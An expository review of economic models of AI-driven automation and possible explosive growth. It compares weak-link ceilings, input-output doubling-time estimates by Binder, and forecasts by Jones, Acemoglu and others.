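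As long as machines that can do all work can be built at some price, rising wages will eventually make them worth buying, even if they stay expensive. What happens to wages after that is uncertain. Trammell and Korinek compare humanoids to immigrants. If the newcomers have the same skills as existing workers, wages return to their old level once there is enough equipment for everyone. If their skills differ, people can gain by specialising. But wages could fall if owners put their money into robots instead of equipment for workers, or if land became scarce.

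### When machines replace people only partly

The elasticity of substitution measures how much firms shift between machines and workers when their relative price changes. It is 1 in the formula with exponents, infinite when machines are perfect substitutes for people, and somewhere between for intermediate cases. With an elasticity of 2, firms use about 2% more machines per worker when machines become 1% cheaper relative to labour.

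As capital accumulates, each unit of it produces less. If the elasticity is above 1, output per unit of capital falls only as far as a floor:

floor = (1/k) × a^(σ/(σ − 1))

Here k is the initial capital-output ratio, a is capital's initial share of income, and σ is the elasticity. Growth can continue on capital alone if the floor multiplied by the reinvested share is higher than depreciation. If the elasticity is 1 or less, the floor is zero, so labour eventually limits growth.

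The table assumes a starting ratio of 2 and 10% depreciation, and gives the growth rate that the economy would settle at.

| Capital's share at the start | Elasticity | Floor | Growth if half is reinvested | Growth if all is reinvested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-third | 2 | 0.06 | Stops | Stops |
| One-third | 5 | 0.13 | Stops | 3% |
| Four-fifths | 2 | 0.32 | 6% | 22% |
| Four-fifths | 5 | 0.38 | 9% | 28% |
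| All | Any above 1 | 0.50 | 15% | 40% |

If capital's share starts at a third and the elasticity of substitution is 2, output would rise about sevenfold and then stop growing, even with everything reinvested. An elasticity of 5 would allow growth to continue, but only slowly. The much faster growth in the lower rows comes mainly from capital's larger share, which would rise as machines took over more of the work. In this model, an industrial explosion requires an elasticity above 1, but that alone is not enough.

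Trammell and Korinek put today's elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at no more than 1. That figure is for machines that need operators, so it is weak evidence about robots that could do the operators' jobs.

### How growth could speed up

If technology is fixed, growth is exponential even at 40% a year, so each doubling takes as long as the last. If the machines also become more productive, the doublings get shorter. Suppose an automated economy reinvests half its output, and output per unit of capital rises by 2% a year. Capital then grows by 15% a year at first, by about 20% after ten years and by 40% after 35. Trammell and Korinek call this double-exponential growth, because the growth rate also grows exponentially.

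Growth can accelerate more sharply if output funds research. Research improves machines, better machines raise output, and higher output funds more research. This feedback can produce hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises with output. If the first doubling took four years and each later doubling took half as long as the one before, output would in theory become infinite after eight years. Real economies would reach limits before then, so the infinite result means only that growth accelerates until something outside the model stops it.

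Whether growth accelerates in this way depends on how quickly returns to research diminish. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) derive a condition for this in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, a review from Epoch AI. Suppose doubling all machines multiplies output by 2^m, and doubling research spending eventually multiplies productivity by 2^r. If m + r is more than 1, doubling both machines and research spending more than doubles output, and growth accelerates.

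They take r to be about 0.32, based on work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues on the American economy. If twice as many machines make twice as much, m is 1, and doubling everything raises output 2.5-fold. If scarce land or energy lowered m, growth would still accelerate as long as m stayed above 0.68.

Machines could also improve by collecting data as they work. In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) model an economy in which each task produces data that makes machines better at it. If the amount of capital is fixed, automation becomes very slow. In their simulations, the economy automates about as many tasks between years 10 and 100 as it does between years 1 and 10.

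The result changes if the economy can build more capital. More machines produce more data, which makes capital more productive and worth using for more tasks. Output then becomes infinite in a finite time, even if tasks are poor substitutes for each other and each extra piece of data helps less than the last. This matters for robots, whose training data is still scarce. But Farboodi and colleagues assume that enough data will eventually make machines competitive at every task, and that data never goes out of date. The first assumption is doubtful for work that relies on touch, which robots still record poorly.

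### Automating production or research

In a 2026 review in the Annual Review of Economics, Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating production would speed up growth more reliably than automating research alone. Once machines can make and run more machines, accumulating them is enough to speed up growth. If AI automates only research, factories still need workers, and growth depends on finding new ideas fast enough to make those workers more productive.

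If ideas become harder to find as quickly as Bloom estimates, automating research would not sustain fast growth. Trammell and Korinek calculate that it would raise long-run growth in output per person from one third to one half of the population growth rate. If the population grew by 1% a year, that would mean a rise from 0.33% to 0.5%.

The early years could be much faster. By their estimate, if AI needed as much computing as a human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. That capacity has been doubling about every ten months. Research also gives much better returns in some fields than in the economy as a whole. Trammell and Korinek put the equivalent of r at about 5 for computer chips and above 1 for software. If returns stayed that high, research alone could produce explosive growth.

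Two things could prevent this. Some experiments have to happen one after another, however many researchers there are, and research may need information that only a larger economy can produce. Even so, automated research could lead to robots that automate production sooner, and the faster growth would then last.

### Two attempts to calculate the growth rate

Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001) gives an early estimate. It assumes that the price of computers halves every two years and that the price of machines able to replace workers falls at the same rate. The economy grows by 4.3% a year before these machines are cheap enough to use and by 45% a year afterwards, doubling every 18 months. Keeping a small part of the work for people lengthens the doubling time to 27 months.

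Almost all of this increase comes from falling computer prices. If computers stopped getting cheaper, Hanson's equation would give growth of only about 4% a year even after machines had replaced workers, because he assumes that doubling all inputs less than doubles output. Motors and gears are unlikely to become cheaper as fast as computers did. If the machines that replaced workers became 10% cheaper each year, growth would be about 16% a year.

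In another version, technology improves with production experience. Lowering the exponent on human labour from 0.25 to 0.241 then cuts the economy's doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. At 0.24, steady growth is impossible and growth keeps accelerating. The model is so sensitive to this exponent that its exact growth rates mean little, though it can still show that acceleration is possible.

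Erdil and Besiroglu leave out technological progress. In their calculation, growth passes 30% a year if the economy reinvests at least 20% of its output and the computing for one AI worker costs $15,000. With a capital-output ratio of 2, the economy would have to reinvest 80%, but AI workers this cheap would lower the ratio to about 0.67.

The $15,000 covers only computing and electricity. Adding a $30,000 robot body for each worker raises the required share to 43% by the same formula, and a $100,000 body raises it to 83%. The price of robots therefore matters much more for automating factories than the headline result suggests. The calculation also treats wear as negligible. Erdil and Besiroglu say the required share would double if capital wore out at 30% a year.

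### What past growth and recent data suggest

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, compares two historical trends. Output per person in the leading economies has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. Growth in world output, however, has sped up over the past 10,000 years. It took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, but only a few hundred to go from 0.3% to 3%.

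Davidson explains both trends with the same loop of people, ideas and output that Karnofsky uses, and says the loop broke in the late nineteenth century. If AI could replace workers and researchers, more output could again lead to more labour and research, and growth could speed up again.

Past growth is a poor guide to when this might happen. Davidson notes that one simple curve fitted to the data reaches infinite output by 2047. Hanson's 2001 paper cited a projection that the world economy would switch to doubling every one to two years around 2025, which did not happen. By contrast, each economist in a survey that Davidson discusses thought it 90% likely that growth in output per person would average less than 5% a year until 2100. But the survey gave them no information about advanced AI or the long-run acceleration of growth, so it is weak evidence about how AGI would affect growth.

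In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2021) searches economic data for early signs of a "singularity", by which he means a large and lasting jump in growth. In one of the paper's simulations, described in Hanson's blog post *Failed Singularity Model*, the productivity of capital improves by 10% a year, and the elasticity of substitution between labour and information capital, such as computers and software, is 1.25. With that elasticity and a capital share of one-third, the floor formula above gives a floor of only 1/243 of today's output per unit of capital. But the 10% annual improvement keeps raising the floor, so growth eventually accelerates.

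Four of the six signs that Nordhaus looked for suggested that a singularity was not approaching. Productivity growth, for example, was slowing rather than rising, according to *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum summary of Nordhaus's paper. Trammell and Korinek report that extending the tests to 2025 doesn't change the conclusions. They also mention unpublished work that found little sign of explosive growth in the supply chains for robots and computers.

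The data are good evidence that no industrial explosion had started by 2025. They are much weaker evidence about what would follow full automation, because they all come from economies that still needed workers. If automated research came first, the usual statistics might give almost no warning.

### How strong the objections are

Erdil and Besiroglu rate nine objections by the chance that each would prevent explosive growth if AI could do most of the work that people do.

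| Chance of preventing it | Objections |
|---|---|
| 10–33% | Regulation; shortages of land, energy or capital; slow automation of some tasks; AI that is too hard to control to use widely; statistics that miss the growth |
| 1–10% | Research being harder than expected; a preference for human-made goods; earlier technologies not having sped up growth; physical limits |

These ratings are judgements rather than measurements. If the objections were independent, the ratings would imply a 9–57% chance that none of the objections prevented explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the objections are linked, since AI that was very good at solving problems would weaken most of them at once. They conclude that if AGI arrives this century, explosive growth this century is about as likely as not (33–66%).

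Their case against regulation relies partly on history. From the 1780s to the 1840s, Britain tried to keep its industrial technology to itself by banning the export of machines and the emigration of skilled workers, but smuggling made the bans largely useless. This shows how hard it is to keep a technology from people who want it, but it is weaker evidence on whether a country could refuse to use robots at home.

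Slow automation is the more serious objection to an industrial explosion, and Erdil and Besiroglu themselves give general-purpose robotics as a likely cause of delay. A 10,000-fold rise in output spread evenly over 80 years would mean growth of only about 12% a year. They consider 30 to 40 years the longest plausible delay, which would bring average growth to between 23% and 31% a year. Growth would probably be uneven, however. Automating the last tasks would remove the last bottlenecks, so much of the rise could come in a short period at the end.

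### What the models leave out

Most of these models assume how much of its output the economy reinvests. Edhan and Hellman (2026) point out in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* that some of the money for automation comes from workers' savings, which could shrink as machines take their jobs. Machines might therefore be able to reproduce themselves before their own earnings could pay for the new machines.

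The simplest models also leave out land and natural resources. When Trammell and Korinek add them, with a 5% share of income, steady improvement in technology no longer makes growth accelerate. Technology that improved by 1% a year would still sustain growth of 20% a year, compared with 1.5% before automation.

This limit is very mild. With fixed technology and half of output reinvested, an economy with a starting capital-output ratio of 2 could multiply its capital by about 90 million before growth stopped. The Earth couldn't hold that much capital, so the formula can't be right for such large increases. Trammell and Korinek accept that resources could eventually limit growth more strongly.

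Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that people have built on about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. If the built-up area had to grow as fast as output, land would run out after a 67-fold increase in output, which would take about 14 years at 30% a year. Taller or denser factories would make the land last longer. Energy use could grow by a larger factor, since people use less than a five-thousandth as much energy as sunlight brings to the Earth's surface.

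Most of the models also treat all capital as interchangeable, but extra robots can't make up for a missing power station, and an office block can't become a blast furnace. An average capital-output ratio can therefore hide a shortage of one machine that all other production depends on.

Construction delays also slow growth. Hanson assumes that new capital is ready instantly and never wears out. Erdil and Besiroglu test a model in which investment takes effect gradually, and they call the loss of growth minor, but it is larger at the growth rates considered here. With a ratio of 2 and 10% depreciation added to their equations, an average delay of two years lowers annual growth from 15% to 11% if the economy reinvests half its output, and from 40% to 24% if it reinvests everything. Delays reduce growth more when growth is fast because more of the economy's capital is still under construction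 at any moment.

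## Tasks that resist automation and the economists' case for slow growth

Economists who expect slow growth doubt that machines will soon do everything the economy needs, and they argue that a small remainder of human work could hold back total output. Few of them deny that an economy run entirely by machines could multiply. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, starts from the fact that American income per person has long grown 2% a year, a rate that electricity, engines, semiconductors and the internet did not change. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) summarises his argument and repeats one of his examples. A desk computer now has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user is nowhere near 100 million times as productive.

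### Why plenty of one thing does little

Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, explains this with weak links. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Radiology is another of his examples. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton advised hospitals to stop training radiologists, but there are now more of them and they earn more, because reading scans is only part of the job.

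In growth theory terms, the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1, which is different from the elasticity between machines and workers. A robot may replace a welder completely, but extra welding can't make up for missing wiring.

When machines make welding cheap, factories spend a smaller share of their money on it and a larger share on wiring, which electricians still do. Employers also have to match what electricians could earn elsewhere, so wiring becomes more expensive even if electricians work no faster than before. Erdil and Besiroglu credit Aghion, Jones and Jones with showing that this effect, known as Baumol's cost disease, can keep growth low even after machines have taken over nearly all tasks.

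Spending on computers fits this account. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports that computers' share of American business income rose from 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, although companies use far more computing than before. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share should have grown. The figures mostly predate the current spending on AI chips, so they cover computers that needed people to use them.

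### How far output could rise

A short calculation gives the limit that weak links set. Let h be the share of total cost that goes to tasks only people can do, and let σ be the elasticity between tasks. Count today's output of the human tasks (H), of the machine tasks (M) and of the whole economy (Y) as 1 each. Then

1/Y^n = h/H^n + (1 − h)/M^n, where n = (1 − σ)/σ

If machines become unlimited, the last term disappears. With a fixed number of people in the human tasks, H stays at 1, and output can rise at most by the factor

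ceiling = h^(σ/(σ − 1))

Suppose people still do 5% of the work. At an elasticity of 0.5, n is 1 and the ceiling on output is 1/0.05, or 20-fold. At 0.2, n is 4 and the ceiling is the fourth root of 20, or only about twofold. With a lower elasticity, output also approaches its ceiling after a smaller increase in machine work. Ten times as much machine work would multiply output by 6.9 at an elasticity of 0.5, but would bring output almost to its ceiling at 0.2.

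The same formula gives Jones's estimates for AI. Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, so unlimited free software would raise output by about 2% at an elasticity of 0.5. Replacing all cognitive labour, which he counts as half of all inputs, would raise GDP by 19%. This figure corresponds to an elasticity of 0.2 and assumes that the displaced office workers do no other work.

The ceiling is much higher if people move into the remaining tasks. In Binder's one-in-20 case, if they were spread evenly over all the tasks at the start, H rises to 20 and the ceiling becomes 20 times as high.

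| Elasticity between tasks | Ceiling if workers stay where they are | Ceiling if all freed workers move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No gain | 20-fold |
| 0.2 | 2.1-fold | 42-fold |
| 0.3 | 3.6-fold | 72-fold |
| 0.5 | 20-fold | 400-fold |

Binder's own calculation uses the top row and assumes that all workers move, so it combines the most pessimistic assumption about elasticity with the most optimistic one about retraining. An explosion would soon reach even the higher ceilings, since an economy that doubled every year would grow 42-fold in about five and a half years.

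The ceiling also depends on what the 5% is a share of. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines already do 81% of the tasks in American business, so much of the shift of workers into the remaining tasks has already happened. If the human share fell from 19% of all tasks to 5%, the number of people per remaining task would rise less than fourfold. At an elasticity of 0.3, their equations give a ceiling of about 8.5 times today's output. If people kept 5% of the tasks they do *now*, which is about 1% of all tasks, the ceiling would be about 90 times today's output.

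The elasticity is uncertain. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, based on studies of how easily firms substitute between capital and labour, most of which give values between 0.3 and 0.7. They treat these estimates as upper limits for the elasticity between tasks, because firms in the studies could also hand whole tasks over to machines.

### What past automation contributed

Jones and Tonetti estimate how much of past American growth depended on automation. They are the first to do so while allowing machines and people to improve at different rates on every task. They use official data on the private business sector from 1950 to 2023, and on farming, computers, cars, software and retail.

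Official data don't record which tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate this. For each sector, the tool listed at least 100 essential tasks that people could in principle do, then estimated how far firms had automated each one in different decades. By these estimates, machines did about a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and have since taken over an average of 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

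Combining these estimates with the official data, Jones and Tonetti find that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. These improvements raised productivity (output for a given amount of capital and labour) mainly because firms kept using machines for new tasks. If machines had improved just as fast but firms had never used them for any task that people still did in 1950, they estimate that at least 87% of productivity growth would have disappeared.

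Jones and Tonetti acknowledged in their January draft that ChatGPT's answers are the weakest part of their method. If the true rate of automation was half the rate in those answers, machines' 3.6-point lead over people shrinks to 0.1 points. The finding that growth depends on moving tasks to machines is plausible on other grounds, but the estimated size of the effect depends on ChatGPT's answers about what factories and farms did decades ago.

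### Two simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti extend the model into the future by adding research. Part of output funds research, which improves machines much more than it improves people. Firms automate a task once a machine can do it more cheaply than a person, and the extra output funds more research.

If AI continues the historical pattern, growth speeds up very slowly, from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than under constant growth. For the first 75 years, it makes almost no difference whether machines eventually do every task or people keep 3% of them forever.

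The other simulation assumes that all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry have. Growth passes 6% a year by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Jones gives a later figure of 13%, which means doubling in a little over five years. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. If some do, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people improve, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.5% a year.

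So even this model produces an explosion once the last weak links are gone, and it differs from Binder's account mainly in when that happens. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post written after a talk by Jones, attributes nearly all of the disagreement to when robots will be able to do general work as well as a typical person. The post predicts that this will happen around 2030 and that growth will reach at least 30% by 2040, whereas the slower simulation implies that such robots will arrive in the 2040s or later. The earlier date relies on AI's rapid progress at cognitive tasks and assumes that physical tasks will follow, but a robot that succeeds only about half the time at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan is still some way from being able to rewire a house.

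The simulations leave out two things that matter for an industrial explosion. Jones and Tonetti fix investment at 20% of output, while Binder gets fast growth largely from an economy that reinvests much more. Jones and Tonetti also assume that machines improve gradually across all tasks. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that the model has no digital workers whose numbers could grow with investment, and no way for AI to speed up AI research in particular. The simulations are a good guide to the effects of AI automating work at a pace already seen somewhere in the economy, but they offer little evidence about a general-purpose robot that could take over thousands of tasks within a few years.

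### Acemoglu's forecast

Daron Acemoglu, who won the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, published a much lower forecast that year. The final version is *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025). He multiplies the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects by the average saving on those tasks. He expects about 5% of tasks to be profitably automated within ten years, raising productivity by roughly 0.55% and GDP by 1% to 1.5% in total over the decade. The productivity gain implies an average saving of about 11% on each affected task.

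Acemoglu's forecast is low because he expects AI to affect few tasks, not because of the ceiling formula. If AI halved the cost of half of all tasks, his multiplication would give a gain of 25%. Binder objects that the analysis in effect freezes AI at its 2023 abilities for ten years. Another critique, *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, argues that it sets aside the most important effects, such as faster research. Aghion and Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's data and calculated a gain of 0.7 percentage points a year, or about 7% over the decade.

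Acemoglu does not seem to have raised his estimate since. Lichtenberg (2026) still gave the same figures in June 2026. In April that year, Acemoglu told a conference in Toronto that widespread automation would not come in the next few years (Hemmadi, 2026, *Any 'huge productivity boom' from AI will take longer than tech expects*). His forecast may have been reasonable for the chatbots of 2023, but it is not evidence about an economy in which machines can do all the work, because it assumes that they will do very little.

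### Which human tasks would matter

Jones and Tonetti give five examples of work that people may keep doing for decades: helping a confused dementia patient through the night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate business deal and playing professional sport. A company that builds robot factories would need electricians and perhaps negotiators, but it could expand without carers, teachers or athletes. Binder makes the same point about doctors, lawyers and babysitters, and it answers the argument that factories can't multiply because people will still want human nurses.

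But it doesn't affect the economists' GDP forecasts. Suppose half of all spending goes to services that only people can provide and half to goods that machines make, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.2 between the two. If the quantity of goods doubled every year for ten years, it would rise about 1,000-fold. By the formula above, total output would rise by only 19%, nearly all of it in the first year. Jones could therefore be right about GDP even if factories multiply as fast as Binder expects.

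Neither point helps if the human task is inside industry. If every new factory needs electricians and machines can't do their work, the ceiling applies to physical output. One reply is that workers freed by automation can retrain as electricians, which raises the ceiling. Another is that companies will try very hard to automate wiring, which could remove the ceiling.

The reward for doing so would be large, and it grows fastest where the bottleneck is most severe. In the example with 5% human work and an elasticity of 0.2, doubling the output of the machine tasks raises the human share of all spending from 5% to 46%. Coey expects such incentives to direct research towards the bottlenecks. Jones and Tonetti's model captures part of this, since its firms switch to machines when wages rise, but its research improves machines at all tasks together and can't concentrate on one. The model also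 fixes the list of tasks, whereas engineers might redesign the factory so that it needs much less wiring, or so that modules arrive already wired.

A task can take a long time to automate even when the reward is large. Jones points out that self-driving cars have taken more than 20 years since the American defence agency DARPA's 2005 desert race, although many companies wanted them. Effort also does little to automate tasks that the law reserves for people, because the obstacle is political.

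Some weak links are physical inputs, such as energy and land, rather than human tasks. Bayesian Investor expects energy to be one of the main limits after 2030. A shortage of power stations can slow growth, but robots can build more of them, so energy is not fixed like H in the formula. Land stays fixed because robots cannot make more of it.

### Slow adoption

Firms can also take years to adopt a machine that already works, which delays growth without capping it. By Jones's account, electricity and computers each took about 50 years to change the economy. The ChatGPT estimates point to a similar pace because they measure how widely firms use a machine, not just whether it exists. At 1.7% a year, the share of tasks left to people halves in about 41 years. In the computer industry, where the rate was 4.2%, it halves in about 17.

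Industrial robots have spread slowly too. After more than half a century, the world has only about one robot for every 56 manufacturing workers, partly because of the cost of programming them. Better AI should reduce that cost.

Binder notes that generative AI has spread faster than the personal computer or the internet did. He expects AI workers to spread more like newly arrived skilled labourers than like cars or trains, since an employer can give them existing work. This is convincing for software that anyone can open in a browser, but a robot has to be bought, delivered and fitted into a production line, and the factory may have to stop during installation. Prices could slow adoption further. Jackson and Kanik (2026) show in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* that a company with a monopoly on AI would charge more for it, so other firms would use less.

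Slow adoption matters more for GDP than for an industrial explosion, which could begin with a few firms. If automated factories made 1% of industrial output and doubled every year, they would match today's entire output in less than seven years, even if no other company bought a robot. But to keep doubling, they would have to make their own gears, steel and electricity or find suppliers that grew as fast as they did, because suppliers that adopted robots slowly would soon limit the factories' growth to their own pace.

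## How fast an automated economy could copy itself

If slow suppliers hold back fast ones, growth depends on how quickly factories, mines and power stations can together produce an equivalent set. The three main ways to estimate this for today's technology are to divide the capital in factories by their yearly output, to calculate how soon a robot pays for itself, and to trace the inputs of every industry at once. The estimates below assume that machines do all the work and owners reinvest all the output. Converting today's economy would take extra time.

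### Capital divided by yearly output

A factory worth $1 billion that adds $1 billion of value a year can produce its own equivalent in one year. If it adds half as much, it takes two years. (Value added is the value of a factory's output minus the cost of the materials, power and services it buys.) Forethought applies this to American manufacturing, which added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital. Dividing the capital by the value added gives about 2.1 years. (The note prints both sums as billions and turns the ratio upside down in a table, but its answer of about two years is right.)

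This simple division treats new factories as idle until the whole set is finished. If each one starts producing at once, capital grows by 2.6/5.4, or 48%, a year and doubles in 1.4 years. But factories also have to replace equipment as it wears out. If a tenth wears out each year, growth falls to 38% and capital doubles in 1.8 years, so the two corrections nearly cancel.

Forethought shortens its estimate of the doubling time to about a year or less, because automated factories could run day and night and be better managed. By Binder's figures, running day and night would shorten the doubling time only to about 15 months, and better management would probably make little further difference.

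The method also leaves out manufacturing's suppliers. Building a factory takes ore, electricity and construction work as well as manufactured parts, and some of these need far more capital to produce. Electricity generation in the United States uses about $7.60 of capital for each dollar of yearly output. An economy that doubled its factories would have to double its power stations too, so the ratio for manufacturing alone probably underestimates the doubling time.

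### Why a robot's payback time is not the doubling time

A robot's payback time is how long it takes to do work worth its cost. Forethought starts from an American manual worker who earns about $40,000 a year. A robot could do three times as much work by running day and night, and could double that if AI controlled it as well as the most productive workers control their bodies. It would then do $240,000 worth of work a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months.

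*The AI Industrial Explosion* values a robot's work at $30 an hour for all 8,760 hours in a year, or about $260,000 a year. A robot mass-produced for $30,000 would pay for itself in six weeks. The two estimates of yearly earnings are close, so nearly all of the difference in payback time comes from the price of the robot.

A robot can earn this money only if it has machines to work with, so production would take much longer than six weeks to double. Suppose wages are half of the value added in manufacturing, in line with Forethought's rough figure for labour costs. Work worth $260,000 a year would then correspond to $520,000 of value added and, at the ratio above, require about $1.08 million of machines and buildings. Ignoring compounding and wear, copying the machines and buildings would take 2.1 years. Copying the robot as well would add only three weeks if it costs $30,000, or ten if it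 costs $100,000.

Forethought also lengthens its five-month payback estimate, partly because, as Shulman pointed out, an economy that doubles in one year can't spread the cost of a new factory over ten years. Each robot's share of that cost would be ten times as large. The payback time would rise to about 13 months if factory costs made up a fifth of the $100,000 price, and to about two years if they made up all of it.

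Building faster also costs more. Factories usually take a year or two to build, and Forethought doubts that anyone could build them in weeks with present technology. It estimates that copying would take one to two years, then returns to an estimate of about a year or less because AI would replace the expensive human planning and engineering included in a robot's price. It gives this method less weight than the ratio of capital to output.

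Payback times for whole industries can be just as misleading. Part four of *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates how long each American industry would take to make as much of its own product as its expansion requires, including what its suppliers use. Oil and gas would take about six weeks, electricity and machine tools four, steel under three, and computing a week and a half. Yet the whole economy takes 31 weeks to double in the same calculation, which leaves out offices and other things that only human workers need.

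The economy is slower because each payback time counts only one product. The figure for steel includes the steel in a new steelworks, but not the machine tools, concrete or power supply. No economy can grow faster than any of its payback times allows, but it can grow much more slowly than all of them. The two come closer when one product is the main bottleneck. If solar panels supplied all the energy, electricity's payback time would be 19 months and the economy would double in about 17. (Doubling can be slightly faster than payback because new capacity starts working at once.)

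### The balance between industries

Binder's method includes all these inputs because it uses input-output tables, the official accounts of trade between industries. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the approach in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and Binder reports that the projection was accurate to within a couple of percentage points. That is some evidence that the tables can predict physical needs, although an automated economy would change much more than the American economy did in those five years.

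The calculation looks for an economy in which every industry grows at the same rate:

(I − A − D)x = gKx

- x is the list of yearly outputs, with one entry for each industry.
- A gives the materials, power and services that each industry uses up per dollar of output.
- D gives the equipment and buildings that each industry has to replace each year, per dollar of output.
- K gives the capital that each industry needs per dollar of yearly output, divided into the goods it consists of.
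- I is the identity matrix, which leaves x unchanged.
- g is the growth rate per year.

The left side is what remains of each good after industries use their materials and replace worn-out capital. The right side is what industries need to expand their capital at the rate g. Nothing goes to consumers or abroad. The highest g at which the two sides balance is the von Neumann growth rate, and the corresponding x shows how large each industry has to be.

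A small economy that makes only machines and steel shows how this works. Each dollar of machines takes 40 cents of steel, and each dollar of steel uses up 20 cents of steel. All capital consists of machines. Machine makers need 50 cents of capital per dollar of yearly output, steelworks need $1.50, and a tenth of all capital wears out each year. If M is the output of machines and S the output of steel, the two balances are:

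- Steel: S − 0.4M − 0.2S = 0
- Machines: M − 0.05M − 0.15S = g(0.5M + 1.5S)

The steel balance gives S = 0.5M, so the economy makes half as much steel as machines. Substituting this into the other balance gives 0.875M = 1.25gM, so g is 0.70. An economy that makes $100 of machines a year needs $125 of capital. It uses $12.50 of the machines to replace worn-out ones and has $87.50 left for growth, which is 70% of its capital. It doubles in one year.

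These figures exclude the cost of labour. If robots are machines like any other and add 5 cents of capital per dollar of yearly output in both industries, total capital rises from $125 to $132.50, and growth falls only to 65%. If the robots cost ten times as much, capital rises to $200 and growth falls to 40%.

### Results for the United States

Binder applies the same balance to 398 American industries in 2017. The capital stock is about $34 trillion, including roughly $7 trillion of public roads, water systems and power companies that private industry depends on. Equipment typically loses 10–20% of its value to wear each year, and buildings and other structures lose 2–4%.

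Binder then adds two industries, one for robot bodies and one for computing. A $30,000 robot working almost non-stop replaces about four full-time workers who cost $70,000 a year each, so replacing each dollar of yearly wages takes roughly 10 cents of robot capital. Computing adds about 5 cents. The 2017 tables have no robot industry, so Binder builds one from similar industries: 40% machinery, 30% electronics, 20% motor vehicles and 10% electrical equipment.

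The table shows how the yearly growth rate changes as he adds each cost.

| Costs included | Plants run as they do now | Plants run day and night, with normal downtime | Plants never stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Twice as much capital for mining, oil and gas | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Building and delivery delays | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |

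With every cost included, the economy doubles in 18 months at today's operating hours, 14 months if plants run day and night with some downtime, and nine months if they never stop. Binder expects an automated economy to fall between the last two. Some downtime is unavoidable because cutting tools wear out and hot equipment has to cool, so the 14-month figure is safer. The calculation assumes that machines wear out at the same rate however hard they work. If wear rose in proportion to output, the growth rate in the 14-month case would fall by about 2.5 percentage points.

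Such an economy would look very different from today's. The table gives the share of output from some of its largest industries, along with robots and data centres.

| Industry | Share now | Share at the fastest growth |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Fabricated metals | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% |
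| Robots | | 1.4% |
| Data centres | | 0.5% |

Robots and data centres together make up less than 2% of output. In his article for a general audience, Binder plays down the effect of a tenfold rise in their cost, but in his technical account the same rise cuts growth from 0.56 to 0.33 a year at today's operating hours, and the doubling time rises from 1.2 to 2.1 years. With plants running day and night, the doubling time rises from about 11 to 18 months.

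Robots that wore out ten times as fast would slow growth less, because the extra robots for new factories would cost the same as before. The effect of computing is harder to judge, because Binder relies on researcher Joe Carlsmith's estimate of the computing needed to match a human brain. The plausible range covers four orders of magnitude, and a tenfold test covers only part of it.

### The cost of waiting

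Binder's method also accounts for building delays, which matter more the faster an economy grows. If builders use materials steadily over a year, the materials sit for an average of about six months before the factory opens. In an economy growing at 0.6 a year, that delay raises the effective cost of the building by a factor of e^(0.6 × 0.5), or about 1.35. The higher cost lowers the estimated growth rate, which in turn lowers the cost of the delay, so Binder repeats the calculation until the two are consistent.

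The rates in the last row of the results table are based on an average wait of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. Longer waits reduce the rates much more. Without the extra mining and energy costs, an average wait of two years for buildings cuts the day-and-night rate from 0.79 to 0.49, even if equipment arrives at once. A two-year average wait would correspond to projects that take about four years.

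Part three of *The AI Industrial Explosion* replaces the two average delays with separate delays for each industry, including the time chip plants and steelworks take to work properly once built. Growth is then 0.68 before extra mining costs, close to the result from similar average delays. This confirms that two averages are a reasonable shortcut, but it doesn't show that real projects would be so quick, because the calculation assumes that permits take no time and that construction is as fast as the best examples on record.

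### Ore, oil and electricity

Rapid growth would use up the best ores first. Miners have gone from copper ore with about 2% metal in 1900 to ore with about 0.5% today. Binder estimates that an economy twice the present size would have to use 0.37% ore, with 1.4 times as much mining capital per tonne of copper as today, and that an economy ten times the present size would have to use about 0.15% ore, with 3.3 times as much. Below roughly 0.1%, copper atoms sit inside ordinary rock minerals instead of separate ore grains, and extracting them would take far more energy.

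Even so, Binder puts the total effect of poorer metal ores on the growth rate at only about 0.02 a year. Aluminium can also replace copper in most electrical equipment. Aluminium motors and transformers are about 1.3 times as large for the same output, which most factories could accept.

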